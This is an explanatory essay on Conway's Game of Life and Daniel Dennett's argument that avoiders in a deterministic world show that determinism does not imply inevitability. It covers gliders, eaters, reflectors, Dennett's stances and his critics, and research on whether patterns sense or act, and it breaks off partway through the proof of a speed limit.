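# Avoidance and Inevitability in Conway's Game of Life: Dennett's Argument About Agency in a Deterministic World

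## What are the Game of Life, determinism and compatibilism?

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of square cells that switch ON and OFF, step by step, under one fixed rule. The British mathematician John Horton Conway devised it in 1970, according to LifeWiki's *Conway's Game of Life*, and Martin Gardner popularized it that October in his *Scientific American* column. Someone chooses which cells start ON and the rule determines everything after that, so the game has no players in the ordinary sense.

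Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher at Tufts University who wrote about minds, evolution and free will. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he argued that some patterns in the Game of Life avoid harm. He concluded that some things are avoidable even in a world where fixed laws determine every step, and so such laws do not make everything inevitable.

### The rule, and one case by hand

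Every cell has eight neighbours, four that share a side with it and four that touch it at a corner. Time moves in separate ticks. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives the rule for each tick. If exactly two of a cell's neighbours are ON, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are ON, the cell is ON at the next tick, whatever it was before. With any other number, it is OFF. Dennett called this rule the entire physics of the "Life world", his name for the grid when he treats it as a small universe.

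Life enthusiasts often describe the same rule in terms of birth and death, though only as an aid to memory. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three.

Suppose three cells in a row are ON and the rest of the grid is OFF. The numbers below are the counts of ON neighbours for the fifteen cells in and around the row, with the three ON cells in brackets.

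```
 1    2    3    2    1
 1   (1)  (2)  (1)   1
 1    2    3    2    1
```

The middle cell has two ON neighbours, which means no change, so it stays ON. The cells at the two ends have one each and go OFF. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come ON. The four cells above and below the ends have two each, so they stay OFF. Every remaining cell has one ON neighbour or none and stays OFF. The row of three has become a column of three, and the same counting changes it back into a row at the next tick. Dennett called this pattern a flasher (its usual name is the blinker), and it alternates for ever unless another pattern comes close enough to alter the counts.

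All the cells change together, and each count uses the old grid. If someone instead worked through the grid cell by cell from the top left, changing each one before moving on, the cell above the middle of the row would already be ON by the time they reached the row's left-hand end. That end would then have two ON neighbours instead of one, and would wrongly stay ON.

### Blocks, gliders and eaters

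Four ON cells in a two-by-two square make a block. Each touches the other three, so each stays ON. No cell outside the square touches more than two of the four, so no other cell turns ON, and the block never changes.

The glider consists of five ON cells. These are its positions over four ticks, with # for ON:

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
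. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At tick 4, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right. On an otherwise empty grid, it repeats this diagonal move every four ticks indefinitely.

An eater is a pattern that can destroy a glider and survive intact. Dennett quoted the science writer William Poundstone's description of the collision. When the glider arrives, a bridge of ON cells forms between the two patterns. At the next tick, the bridge turns OFF from overcrowding, along with parts of both patterns. The eater's remaining cells then grow back into its original shape, while the glider's die out. The process takes four ticks.

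Cells in the Game of Life stay in place and only switch ON and OFF. To say that a glider travels or an eater survives is to describe patterns of cells, one level up. Statements at this level also need a proviso that the rule itself does not, since a glider travels diagonally only if nothing gets in its way.

### The physical, design and intentional stances

Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. Taking the physical stance towards a glider means applying the rule to every cell near it, tick after tick. The prediction is never wrong, but looking 400 ticks ahead takes 400 rounds of counting. The design stance relies on what a thing is built to do or regularly does. Anyone who knows how gliders behave can predict at once that this one will be 100 cells down and 100 across after 400 ticks, though the prediction will be wrong if stray debris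 breaks it up on the way. *Dennett's Ark*, a review of Dennett in the London Review of Books, gives examples from outside the Game of Life, using the weather for the physical stance and a computer for the design stance.

The intentional stance predicts a thing's behaviour from the beliefs and desires it would be rational for it to have. It does not help with a glider, because "it wants to go south-east" yields no prediction that the design stance had not already supplied. Dennett's example was a much larger pattern, a universal computer running a chess program. Mathematicians have proved that someone could in principle build such a computer inside Life, with streams of gliders for its tape. Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells, which at one millimetre per cell would fill a screen three kilometres across. An observer who knew that the pattern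 was playing chess could forecast its next configuration by working out a good move for White. Dennett compared this with computing a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. The forecast could be wrong, because the program might play badly. The method also raises the question of whether the patterns it relies on are really there, which Dennett answered with a theory of "real patterns".

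People who build things in Life work almost entirely from the design stance, because nobody could find an interesting starting position by trial and error at the level of single cells. The philosopher Helen Steward, Dennett's most detailed critic on this argument, repeats his figure that a million-by-million grid has two to the trillionth power possible starting positions (Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*).

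### Determinism, forwards and backwards

Dennett took his definition of determinism from Peter van Inwagen, a philosopher on the opposite side of the free will debate. Determinism is the thesis that "there is at any instant exactly one physically possible future", where "physically possible" means possible given the exact state of the world at that instant and the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* gives an equivalent definition in terms of possible worlds (complete ways a world might be). A world is deterministic if any world with the same laws that matches it exactly at one time also matches it at every later time.

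Life meets this definition. A cell's next state depends on nine cells, itself and its eight neighbours, and the rule gives one result for each of the 512 possible combinations. Every grid therefore has exactly one successor, so two runs that start from identical grids stay identical at every later step. Steward adds the one necessary condition, that nobody interferes from outside, for instance by switching on a cell during a run.

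The same reasoning does not work in reverse. Two different grids can have the same successor, so *F*(*G*) = *F*(*H*) does not guarantee that *G* and *H* were alike. The extracts from *Freedom Evolves* on the reading-notes site Book Excerptise include an example, in which a block with one cell removed becomes a block again at the next tick. Each of the three remaining cells touches the other two and stays ON. The empty corner touches all three and comes ON. No other cell has more than two ON neighbours, so no others come ON. The three cells form an L that can face four ways, and a block also produces itself, so a block has at least five possible predecessors. An empty grid has even more, because Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, considered it obvious that a single ON cell or any pair vanishes at the first tick, wherever it stands.

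Some grids cannot arise from any earlier grid. Edward Moore and John Myhill proved in 1963 that a cellular automaton of Life's type has such patterns, called Gardens of Eden, if and only if two different finite patterns evolve into the same one. Life meets this condition because the L and the block both evolve into the block. Researchers constructed a Garden of Eden in 1971 in a box of 33 cells by 9, according to the programmers' wiki Esolang.

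In the best-known picture of determinism, which Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814, an intellect that knew every force and position in nature could know the past as well as the future. With a full view of the Life grid, such an intellect could work out the whole future but often could not recover the previous tick. Life still counts as deterministic, because van Inwagen's definition concerns only the future. The worry about free will also concerns the future, since people fear that the past fixes what they will do.

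Determinism is also different from predictability. A world can be deterministic even if no one could know its laws, or know its state exactly enough to use them. In Life we can know both exactly, which is much of its appeal as an example. We have no such knowledge of our own universe, and physicists and philosophers still dispute whether quantum mechanics shows it to be indeterministic. Dennett did not need to settle that dispute, because a single deterministic world that lacks some feature, even a toy world, is enough to show that determinism does not *imply* that feature.

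### Why determinism is not fatalism

Someone throws a baseball at a woman's head. She sees it coming and ducks, and it misses her. If determinism is true, the throw, the light that reached her eyes and the movement of her neck all followed from earlier conditions and the laws of nature. Her ducking was still one of the causes of the miss, and if she had been looking the other way, the ball would have hit her. Fatalism, by contrast, is the thesis that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. On that view, the ball would have missed her even if she had stood still.

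Dennett used the baseball example himself in a 2003 interview with Reason, *Pulling Our Own Strings*, where he described fatalism as "determinism with you left out". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers on both sides of the free will debate think it is a mistake to infer from determinism that choices make no difference. The encyclopedia's example of the mistake comes from Baron d'Holbach, who in 1770 compared a man to a swimmer whom the current carries along whether he consents or not. If determinism is true, the swimmer's strokes have causes of their own, but they still affect where he ends up.

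The baseball example has a counterpart in the Game of Life. A glider on course for a block may reach it, but if someone sets up the grid with a suitably placed eater in its path, the glider never arrives. The grid evolves deterministically with or without the eater.

### Compatibilism and incompatibilism

Even with fatalism set aside, philosophers disagree about whether determinism rules out free will. Incompatibilism holds that if determinism is true, nobody has free will. Compatibilism denies this. Neither view includes a claim about whether our world is deterministic. An incompatibilist who thinks it is, and concludes that we lack free will, is a hard determinist. An incompatibilist who thinks we have free will, and concludes that determinism is false, is a libertarian (in a sense unrelated to politics). Most compatibilists also believe that people have free will, though compatibilism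 does not require it.

Incompatibilists have two main kinds of argument. The first holds that a free action must have its source in the person, and that if determinism is true, our actions are ours only in the sense in which a chess computer's moves are its own. The second holds that freedom requires real alternatives, and that determinism leaves only one thing a person can do. Dennett discusses and rejects a well-known argument of the second kind, the consequence argument, in *Freedom Evolves*. Vallicella sets out its steps in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and events in the distant past completely fix whether I go or stay. Neither the laws nor the distant past is up to me. So whether I go or stay is not up to me, and an action that is not up to me is not free.

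A compatibilist has to show where this argument goes wrong, or explain what "up to me" can mean for a creature whose decisions have sufficient causes. One influential approach identifies the person with some of her motives, such as her values, and counts an action as free when it comes from those motives.

An incompatibilist must deny that anything in Life has free will, however large or complex, because the rule is deterministic. A compatibilist can agree that nothing anyone has built in Life is free, but on the grounds that gliders and eaters lack the abilities that freedom requires.

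Dennett was a compatibilist, and he told Reason magazine that we have more freedom if determinism is true than if it is not. He gave the example of someone who has to cross a field in a thunderstorm. If the lightning follows reliable patterns, she may be able to learn when it will strike and time her run, but if it is purely random, she has no way to predict it. He also said that he most wanted the book to break the habit of linking determinism with inevitability. He pointed out that "inevitable" means unavoidable, and that the world contains many creatures that are good at avoiding things.

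## How does Dennett get from avoidance to the claim that not everything is inevitable?

Dennett makes his case in the second chapter of *Freedom Evolves*, "A Tool for Thinking about Determinism". According to the course notes in Gonzaga University's *MAR 10*, the chapter defends three claims: determinism does not imply inevitability, indeterminism would not give anyone free will, and people in a deterministic world have real options. The argument from Life supports the first claim and grew out of his reply, almost twenty years earlier, to a different worry.

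### Determined thunderstorms

In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett asked whether anyone in a deterministic world can really deliberate. Deliberating seems to mean choosing between possible futures, and determinism leaves only one. As Pollack (2008) recounts in *The Choice Is Yours*, Dennett considered several forms of this worry. The crudest is that nobody deliberates at all, which is plainly false. A more careful form is that people deliberate but to no effect. Dennett answered it with an example of two prisoners. One spends his days plotting revenge but achieves nothing and dies in his chains. His cellmate plots in much the same way, escapes and carries out his plans. Both men live in the same deterministic world, so determinism cannot be what made the dead man's plotting useless.

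The remaining complaint is that determined deliberation is not *real* deliberation. Dennett replied by asking whether a determined thunderstorm is not a real thunderstorm. Whether this is a good reply depends on what deliberation is like. A determined thunderstorm is real because nothing in the idea of a thunderstorm requires that it might not have happened. A determined draw, however, is not a random draw. Dennett himself stated the incompatibilist objection that deliberation is like the random draw, because a person who really deliberates has more than one branch open to her.

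Danny Yee (1993), reviewing *Elbow Room*, notes that its chapter on deliberation compares definitions of "opportunity" and "avoidable". In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett focused on avoidance and gave much the same reply. He also had a better example in Conway's Game of Life, which is clearly deterministic.

### How Life hackers protect their patterns

Dennett quoted some shop talk from "hackers", his name for people who build things in Life, and Steward reproduces it. In one passage, a loaf, a stationary pattern of seven cells, reacts with the junk from a nearby explosion of cells and then reappears without leaving any debris. But a stray glider will hit the remains of the reaction before they have faded. There is no room for an ordinary eater, so the hacker blocks the glider with two other stationary patterns, a block and a "tub with tail". The other passage describes a reflector, a device that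 sends gliders in a new direction. An incoming glider hits a boat, a stationary pattern of five cells, and the collision produces a new pattern, which the device steers round to rebuild the boat.

Both passages are about objects, what they can do, and what might damage them. Many of these abilities are protective. A pattern can destroy an attacker, deflect it, move out of its way or grow back after a hit. Dennett introduces the word "avoid" here to describe patterns that are good at escaping harm.

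So far, though, only the hacker has shown foresight. She works out that a glider will come and puts an eater in its path before the run begins. The eater would sit in the same place even if no glider came. If this were the only kind of avoidance connected with Life, a critic could say that the avoiding happens outside the deterministic world, and that we can therefore learn nothing from Life about whether avoidance and determinism are compatible. Nor can the hacker step in partway through to save her pattern, because that would break the determinism. Dennett therefore needed a kind of avoidance that didn't depend on the hacker.

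### Moving the foresight into the pattern

The next part of the chapter is titled "Can we get the Deus ex machina?", according to the contents list in the USI Library catalogue. A *deus ex machina* is a god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage by crane to resolve the plot. Dennett's gods are the hackers, and he uses the pun to ask whether we can get them out of the machine.

Dennett's answer, according to the summary from Gonzaga University, was to build the hacker's research and development into the pattern itself. This is possible because Life has been proven able to contain a universal computer. A pattern that contains one could in principle take in information about an approaching glider, work out where it will land and respond before it arrives. An observer could best predict such a pattern by switching from the design stance to the intentional stance, and asking what the pattern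 has detected and what it would have to do to stay intact.

A distinction that Dennett took from Gary Drescher, a theorist of artificial intelligence, makes the change clearer, although Dennett was talking about people when he drew it in his Reason interview. A situation-action machine follows a list of rules of the form "in situation X, do A". A choice machine works out what would probably happen if it took each possible action, then picks one according to how much it values each result. An eater is at best a situation-action machine with one rule. A pattern with the hacker's foresight inside it would be a choice machine.

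Dennett was describing what Life permits in principle, which leaves open whether any pattern in Life really avoids anything. The plan also has an obvious difficulty, because if a hacker has to design the clever pattern, she is still involved, though less directly.

Dennett dealt with this by appealing to evolution, in a section titled "From slow-motion avoidance to Star Wars". Natural selection produces the slow kind of avoidance. His example was the way genomes have coped with parasitic genes, stretches of DNA that get copied from generation to generation without doing the organism any good. Lineages that happen upon a remedy for the problem these genes create tend to outlast those that do not. Looking back, we can describe this as if someone had noticed the problem and acted, but nobody did. The individual organisms without the remedy avoided nothing, and only the lineage can be said to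 have avoided the harm, over a very long time.

At the other end of the scale is a creature that detects an approaching threat and responds within moments. Selection can produce such creatures because those that detect danger earlier tend to leave more offspring. Dennett concluded that natural selection, which has no foresight, can produce creatures that have it.

Dennett had already described one stage of this development in *Elbow Room*, in a passage that Meacham (2014) quotes in *Freedom and the Game of Life*. He wrote that a creature takes a major step when it becomes sensitive to patterns in its own reactions as well as in its surroundings. In his review of *Freedom Evolves*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer (2003) describes a similar stage, when creatures can think about threats to their interests and plans and make choices that help them escape those threats.

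None of these steps seems to require indeterminism. Evolution needs copying, variation and selection, and the variation can come from fully determined copying errors. A large enough Life grid could therefore, in principle, contain creatures that avoid harm without any hacker having designed them. Dennett did not show that such evolution would occur in Life, but he needed only the claim that the rule does not exclude it.

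### The argument in numbered steps

Once he had his avoiders, Dennett stated the argument in five lines. The numbering is Steward's, with P for premise and C for conclusion:

- P1. Some deterministic worlds contain "avoiders avoiding harms".
- C1. So in some deterministic worlds, avoiders avoid some things.
- P2. Anything that someone avoids is avoidable, or "evitable".
- C2. So there are deterministic worlds where not everything is inevitable.
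- C3. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

Everything Dennett said about hackers, eaters and evolution is meant to support P1. C1 only restates part of P1. P2 is an instance of the logical principle that whatever happens can happen. If the woman in the earlier example avoided the baseball, she must have been able to avoid it.

C2 follows from P2 only if "inevitable" means "unavoidable". On that reading, if something in a world is avoidable, then not everything in that world is inevitable.

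C3 follows from C2 because one deterministic world with something evitable in it, even a toy world, is a counterexample to the claim that determinism makes everything inevitable.

A critic can reject P1 by denying that anything in a deterministic world really avoids harm. Or she can accept P1 and question the inference from P2 to C2, because the harms that avoiders avoid did not happen, and it is not obvious that their being avoidable implies anything about the events that did. Steward takes the second course, granting P1 for the sake of argument. Dennett spent most of his effort defending P1.

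### Conrad's objections

He did so through an imaginary sceptic called Conrad, who keeps insisting that the avoidance in a deterministic world is not the real thing.

Conrad first objects that the pattern did not really avoid anything, because the starting grid guaranteed its escape. Dennett replies that determined avoidance is real avoidance, and asks what the difference is supposed to be. Like the thunderstorm reply, this puts the burden on Conrad to say what determined avoidance lacks, but it cannot satisfy someone who already believes that avoiding a thing, unlike being a thunderstorm, requires an open alternative.

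Conrad argued that real avoidance "involves changing something that was going to happen into something that doesn't happen", and that nobody ever does this in a deterministic world, because only one thing was ever going to happen. Dennett replied with the example of a baseball flying at you. If you duck, he asked, in what sense was it going to hit you? Evolution has built into you a system for responding to things that fly at you. Dennett wrote that the ball was "never really going to" hit you, precisely because it triggered that system.

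In the Reason interview he said the opposite, that the ball *was* "going to" hit you until you saw it and ducked. The two statements are consistent because they use "going to" in different senses. One is a forecast from the ball's path alone, which leaves out anything you might do, and by that forecast the ball was going to hit you. The other is a forecast from the complete state of the world, including your eyes and nerves, from which Laplace's all-knowing intellect would have predicted a miss.

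The interviewer also asked whether determinism means that President Kennedy's assassination was already on its way when the universe began. In reply, Dennett relied on a forecast that leaves out what people do. He said that no trajectory guaranteed the assassination regardless of what anyone did, and that if Kennedy had overslept, it would not have happened the way it did.

In baseball, a batter may also be able to dodge a pitch but choose not to. He gets to walk to first base if the ball hits him, so he may let it hit him on purpose. Dennett called this avoiding avoiding. A batter could also have a reason to resist that temptation, and he would then be avoiding avoiding avoiding. The ball may follow the same path whether it hits a sleeping batter or one who wants the free base. The two cases differ in what the batter could detect and do, and this is so whether or not determinism is true.

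Conrad next proposes that real avoidance changes the outcome. Dennett replies that people can change only *anticipated* outcomes. As the ball approaches, you expect it to hit you, and by ducking you make that expectation false. The actual outcome, a miss, happens once, and nobody changes it into something else.

This is the most convincing reply because it does not depend on determinism. Suppose the world is indeterministic and the ball has an even chance of hitting you until the last moment. Whatever happens is still the actual outcome, and you have not changed it from some other actual outcome. If real avoidance meant altering what actually happens, nobody could avoid anything in any world, whether or not it is deterministic.

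An incompatibilist can still fall back on a weaker demand. She can say that really avoiding a harm means preventing something that *might* have happened, given everything exactly as it was. Determinism excludes that possibility. Whether avoiding a baseball requires such a possibility depends on what "might have happened" and "could have happened" mean, a question Dennett left to his third chapter.

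Finally, Conrad argued that a Life pattern that can dodge has this power only because of the starting grid and the rule, so it has the power inevitably. Dennett answered that Conrad was assuming the disputed link between "determined" and "inevitable". The past determines which powers a creature has, but it does not follow that what the creature does with them is inevitable. This defence is fair, since Conrad offered no argument for the link, but it does not show that the link is false. Dennett needed his claim about the meaning of "inevitable" to show that.

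### "Inevitable by whom?"

Dennett said the chapter's main idea was that we need to take the etymology of "inevitable" seriously. The word combines a negative prefix with the Latin *evitare*, "to avoid". English also has a rarely used positive form, "evitable", which Dennett revived because he wanted a word for what avoiders bring into the world.

Dennett stresses the word's history because Conrad still feels that there must be *some* sense of "inevitable" in which everything in a deterministic world is inevitable. Dennett challenges him to say what "inevitable" in that sense adds to "determined". If it adds nothing, then "determinism implies inevitability" means only that what is determined is determined, which gives nobody a new reason to worry.

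Dennett suggested that the word "inevitable" adds a reference to an agent, and asked, "Inevitable by whom?" The agent cannot be the universe as a whole, since the universe "isn't an agent with an interest in avoiding anything". It also cannot be everyone, because some creatures in a deterministic world are better than others at avoiding things. On this view "inevitable" works like "unliftable". A crate may be unliftable for a child but easy for a crane to lift, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is unliftable without saying for whom.

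Steward objects that a word's origin does not determine its present meaning, and that "inevitable" also has an impersonal sense that involves no agent. Conrad's case largely depends on whether she is right.

However we define "inevitable", Dennett's sense of the word marks a difference that matters in practice. In an essay adapted from the book and published by Outlook India, he compared two inherited diseases. People with the gene for phenylketonuria can escape its effects by avoiding food that contains phenylalanine. For people with the mutation for Huntington's disease, Dennett could name nothing in 2003 that would help, and he quoted the science writer Matt Ridley, who called the disease "pure fatalism". Genes cause both diseases, but people could act in time to prevent only the effects of phenylketonuria.

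In the essay, Dennett argued that a meaningful choice requires both information and a course of action for it to guide, and that either is useless without the other. This is why, he argued, many people who are likely to carry the Huntington's mutation decline a simple test that would tell them almost for certain. They could do nothing with the result. If researchers found a treatment, Dennett expected the same people to be the first to take the test. The disease would then be at least partly evitable, though nothing about determinism would have changed.

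Dennett applied the same idea to the history of life. He told *Reason* that the capacity to avoid has been evolving for billions of years, and that there has been a "veritable explosion of evitability on this planet". A later defence of his position, *Does Determinism imply Inevitability* (2023), also credits natural selection with making inevitable events less common over time. These claims make sense only if "inevitable" means that agents cannot avoid the event. In a deterministic world every event is determined, so the proportion of determined events could not fall.

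Dennett also uses an example of random lightning to argue that inevitability can exist without determinism, and he even calls determinism a friend of those who dislike inevitability. The example shows that some unavoidable harms don't come from determinism, but it does not show that avoiders need determinism. Someone who knows that lightning is likely can stay indoors, even if no one could ever predict where a given bolt will strike. An avoider can manage with merely reliable patterns, and an indeterministic world may have plenty of those.

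## Can a pattern in Life really avoid anything?

Steward grants Dennett's first premise, that some deterministic worlds contain avoiders avoiding harms, but warns that it may be problematic. One way to check it is to look at the patterns people have found and built in Life.

The woman who ducked under the baseball avoided it, because she detected the ball and her response kept it from hitting her. A rock that the ball happens to miss is also undamaged, but nobody would say that it avoided anything. It is obvious what counts as harm to the woman, but less obvious for a pattern in Life, because someone has to decide which arrangements of cells count as the same pattern continuing. So we can ask of any pattern whether it detects the threat, whether its response prevents the harm, and what would count as its survival.

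### A glider meets an eater, then a block

Suppose a glider passes ten cells to one side of a block. No cell ever borders both patterns, so every cell in and around the block has the same number of live neighbors as it would on an otherwise empty grid. The block is in the same position as the rock.

The eater is a better candidate. The most familiar kind has seven ON cells in the shape of a fishhook, and Bill Gosper discovered in 1971 that it could eat other patterns, according to LifeWiki's *Eater 1/Snippet*. Here is what the rule produces when a glider comes down from the upper left and meets the eater's corner:

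```
tick 0      tick 1      tick 2      tick 3      tick 4
..#.....    .#......    ..#.....    ........    ........
#.#.....    ..##....    ...#....    ..#.....    ........
.##.....    .###....    .#......    ........    ........
....##..    ...###..    .....#..    ....##..    ....##..
....#.#.    ....#.#.    ...##.#.    ....#.#.    ....#.#.
......#.    ......#.    ......#.    ......#.    ......#.
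......##    ......##    ......##    ......##    ......##
```

At tick 1, two cells come ON that an undisturbed glider would not have produced, one diagonally adjacent to the eater's corner cell and the other directly to its left. These two cells are the bridge in Poundstone's description. Each comes ON because it had three ON neighbours, some in the glider and some in the eater. At tick 2, the bridge goes OFF because its cells had five and four ON neighbours. The eater's corner cell also had four, so it goes OFF too, and a stray cell comes ON at the eater's left side. At tick 3, the corner cell comes back ON because it had exactly three ON neighbours, including the stray cell, which now goes OFF. Only one cell of the glider remains, and it goes OFF at tick 4.

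If a block replaces the eater, with its upper left cell where the eater's corner was, and the same glider hits it, the same bridge forms at tick 1. But the block's lower left cell then has four ON neighbours, so it goes OFF at tick 2, along with the corner. The eater's cell in that position had only three, because the eater has a gap where the block has its fourth cell. The block is down to two cells at tick 3, and the grid is empty at tick 4. The two cases differ only in the shape of the pattern the glider hits, so the eater's shape makes the difference to its survival.

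Detection is harder to find. The eater's seven cells don't change until tick 2, when it loses its corner, so the glider's first effect on the eater is the damage itself. If a woman learned about a baseball only when it broke her nose, we would not say she had avoided it, however well her nose healed. The eater avoids destruction in the sense that it recovers from the hit, but it does not avoid the hit.

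Even "recovers" depends on what counts as an eater. At tick 2, the grid contains six of the eater's cells and a stray one, which is not an eater on a strict definition. In their work on gliders, *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) treat any disruption of a pattern's organization as the end of the pattern. A looser standard, which counts a pattern as surviving if it re-forms straight after a disruption, would have put the boundary between survival and destruction elsewhere. By their strict standard, the glider destroys the eater and the debris produces a new one in the same place. Most people would probably prefer the looser standard here, since six of the seven cells stay ON throughout. The choice is harder in some rarer reactions recorded on LifeWiki, in which the eater's whole tail disappears and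 then comes back.

The eater also survives only certain collisions. According to the Life Lexicon, a glossary of the game, the fishhook can eat a glider and the two smaller of the standard spaceships that travel along a row or column, but not the heavyweight one. In the 1970s Dave Buckingham found a larger eater that, according to the Life Lexicon, can eat a glider in a position that would destroy the fishhook and can handle gliders on four adjacent lanes, though it takes longer to recover from each one. The Life Lexicon lists the block as the first known eater, because it can eat the beehives (stationary six-cell patterns) that a moving pattern called the queen bee leaves behind.

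The fishhook eater supports Dennett on one point, because it can arise without a hacker to build it. It is the thirteenth most common stationary pattern on Catagolue, Adam Goucher's online census of the patterns that turn up in Life. Gosper discovered what it could do, but he did not give it the ability. If such an eater avoids anything, it does so without anyone's foresight, unlike an eater that a hacker has placed to guard something else.

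### Reflectors

Buckingham's reflector, the one in the shop talk that Dennett quoted, is stable, meaning that it stays still between gliders and returns to its starting state after each one. When a glider hits the reflector's boat, a pattern called a B-heptomino forms and turns into another active pattern, a Herschel. The Herschel travels through a series of conduits to the place where the boat reappears. Passing through just one of these conduits takes 119 ticks.

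The boat is missing in the meantime, so a second glider that arrives too soon will not meet the pattern that was supposed to receive it. Builders call the shortest safe interval between gliders the repeat time. According to the Life Lexicon, Paul Callahan got a reflector's repeat time down to 575 ticks in November 1998, and Stephen Silver reduced it to 497 a few days later. In 2001 Dave Greene found a reflector with a repeat time of 202 ticks that sent gliders back the way they came. The fastest right-angled reflector listed in LifeWiki's *Snark* needs 43 ticks. Mike Playle found it in April 2013. It fits in a box of 23 cells by 17, and its parts include two fishhook eaters and a block.

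A reflector does more than an eater. The collision sets off a sequence that repairs the device and replaces the incoming glider with one heading in another direction. The device still can't respond before the collision, because the sequence starts when the glider hits the boat. Its builder also wanted it to redirect gliders, and whether that goal could belong to the device itself is a separate question.

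Some reflectors do respond to more than the latest collision. Sergei Petrov discovered one in July 2013, described in the Life Lexicon's entry *CC semi-Snark*, that sends out one glider for every two that arrive. The first glider changes the device, so an identical second glider has a different result. This is a very small memory, but because of it an observer cannot predict the response from the incoming glider alone.

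Reflectors also show how hard it is to apply one standard of survival consistently. If the boat survives because an identical boat appears at the end, the glider seems to survive too, because an identical glider appears at the end, facing another way. One reply is that the boat, unlike the glider, reappears in the same place inside a device that was there all along. Anyone who accepts this reply should say that the reflector survives and that the boat is a part it replaces. On the strict standard, neither the boat nor the glider survives. Beer applied that standard to the devices that enthusiasts use to turn gliders, and in every case he examined, the device destroyed the glider and made another one several ticks later.

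### What can a glider sense?

That observation comes from Beer's most detailed study of a single pattern, *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), in which he tried to find every immediate disturbance that a glider can survive. Beer was testing ideas from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who held that a living thing continually remakes the organization that defines it, and that it "knows" its surroundings through the changes it can undergo without losing that organization. He counted the OFF cells bordering the glider's five ON cells as part of the glider, because it could not move correctly if any of them were ON. A ring of 24 more cells surrounds these, each either ON or OFF, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings.

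Beer tried every possible surrounding on both of the glider's basic shapes, the wedge and the rocket, and checked whether there was still a glider one tick later. The wedge survived in 72,440 surroundings and the rocket in 22,496, so 99.57 per cent were lethal to the wedge and 99.87 per cent to the rocket. The surroundings that a glider survives fall into six classes according to what it becomes. Two classes have no effect on it. In others it changes shape or orientation, and in two of those it reverses direction.

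When a glider turns back from an obstacle, the turn is just what the rule produces from those particular cells. It looks like avoidance, but it doesn't happen because the surroundings are dangerous, and in nearly all dangerous surroundings the glider breaks up. The two classes that produce the turn make up well over half of the wedge's survivable surroundings, but the turn doesn't usually save the glider for long. When Beer let the surroundings evolve under the rule as well, the wedge was still a glider after one tick in 72,440 cases. Only 4,458 of these lasted to the second tick, and 2,241 lasted more than ten.

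Beer did find a standard of harm that nobody imposes from outside. A glider's own organization determines which surroundings it can survive, and he described those as good for the glider and the rest as bad. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo had objected that this kind of standard allows only survival and destruction, with no better or worse. He thought that a creature for which things matter must also regulate itself in relation to the limits of what it can survive. Beer replied that a surviving glider's state affects what it can survive next, so different surroundings do amount to different valuations of its situation. His figures support the claim that state affects survival, since a glider in its wedge shape can survive more than three times as many surroundings as one in its rocket shape. But a glider alternates between the two shapes regardless of which is safer.

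Di Paolo's condition is close to what Dennett needs, and the later paper shows that a glider does not meet it. Beer and colleagues added a second ring of 32 cells because a moving glider takes over cells from the first ring, and the second ring helps determine the states of those cells. They counted every arrangement of a glider with both rings and found that roughly one in 800 still has a glider at the next tick. The glider responds to the first ring but cannot sense the second, even though some cells there help determine whether it survives. So nothing in a glider could respond to danger before the danger reaches it.

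In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) wanted a definition of action that could apply to gliders. They faced a version of Conrad's worry, because the rule already determines everything that happens on the grid and no pattern can add to it. They accepted this and defined action by comparing two possible histories. A pattern acts at a given moment if some other pattern could occupy the same cells, with identical surroundings, and do something different at the next step.

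For example, take a glider heading south-east on an otherwise empty grid. A glider heading north-west could occupy the same square of nine cells with the same empty surroundings, and one tick later the two would differ. So the glider acts merely by flying. An observer who could see only the surroundings would not be able to tell which way it was about to go. In the usual mathematical model of an agent and its environment, Biehl and Polani show that an agent can act in this sense exactly when

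H(next state of agent | current state of environment) > 0,

where H measures how much uncertainty about the agent's next state remains for someone who knows the environment. In Life, the uncertainty disappears as soon as one also knows the pattern's own cells. The definition shows that a pattern's behaviour can depend on what is inside it even when the rule determines everything. It does not require the behaviour to be of any use to the pattern, though, and Biehl and Polani state that an account of goal-directedness is still missing.

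They define perception in a similar way, by keeping the pattern's past fixed, varying its surroundings and seeing what happens to the pattern next. Two surroundings that have the same effect on it count as the same perception, much as in Beer's classes. If we take the eater to be its seven cells, for example, the glider at its corner at tick 0 makes no difference to them at tick 1, so the eater does not yet perceive it. The bridge at tick 1 does make a difference, because it causes the eater to lose its corner.

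### How much warning can a pattern get?

To duck a ball, a person needs information about it before it arrives. In Life, a cell's next state depends only on the cell and its neighbours, so a pattern can respond to a distant glider only if something carries a signal from the glider to the pattern. The pattern can avoid the glider only if that signal can arrive first.

Conway proved in 1970 that patterns crossing empty space have a speed limit, and *Spaceship Speed Limits in "B3" Life-Like Cellular Automata* (Johnston, 2009) gives the proof. Suppose that at tick 0 every ON cell is on or to the upper left of a diagonal line of cells running from lower left to upper right. Let X be a cell two lines ahead. Only three of X's neighbours can be ON at tick 1, and X can be ON at tick 2 only if all three are. They are C, a cell on the original line, and U and V, two cells on the line between.

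U and V must have come ON at tick 1, so each had exactly three ON neighbours at tick 0. Each has only three neighbours on or behind the original line, so all of these must have been ON. They include C and four of C's neighbours. With four ON neighbours at tick 0, C went OFF at tick 1. X could come ON only if C was ON at tick 1, so X stays OFF, and a pattern can advance by at most one line every two ticks.

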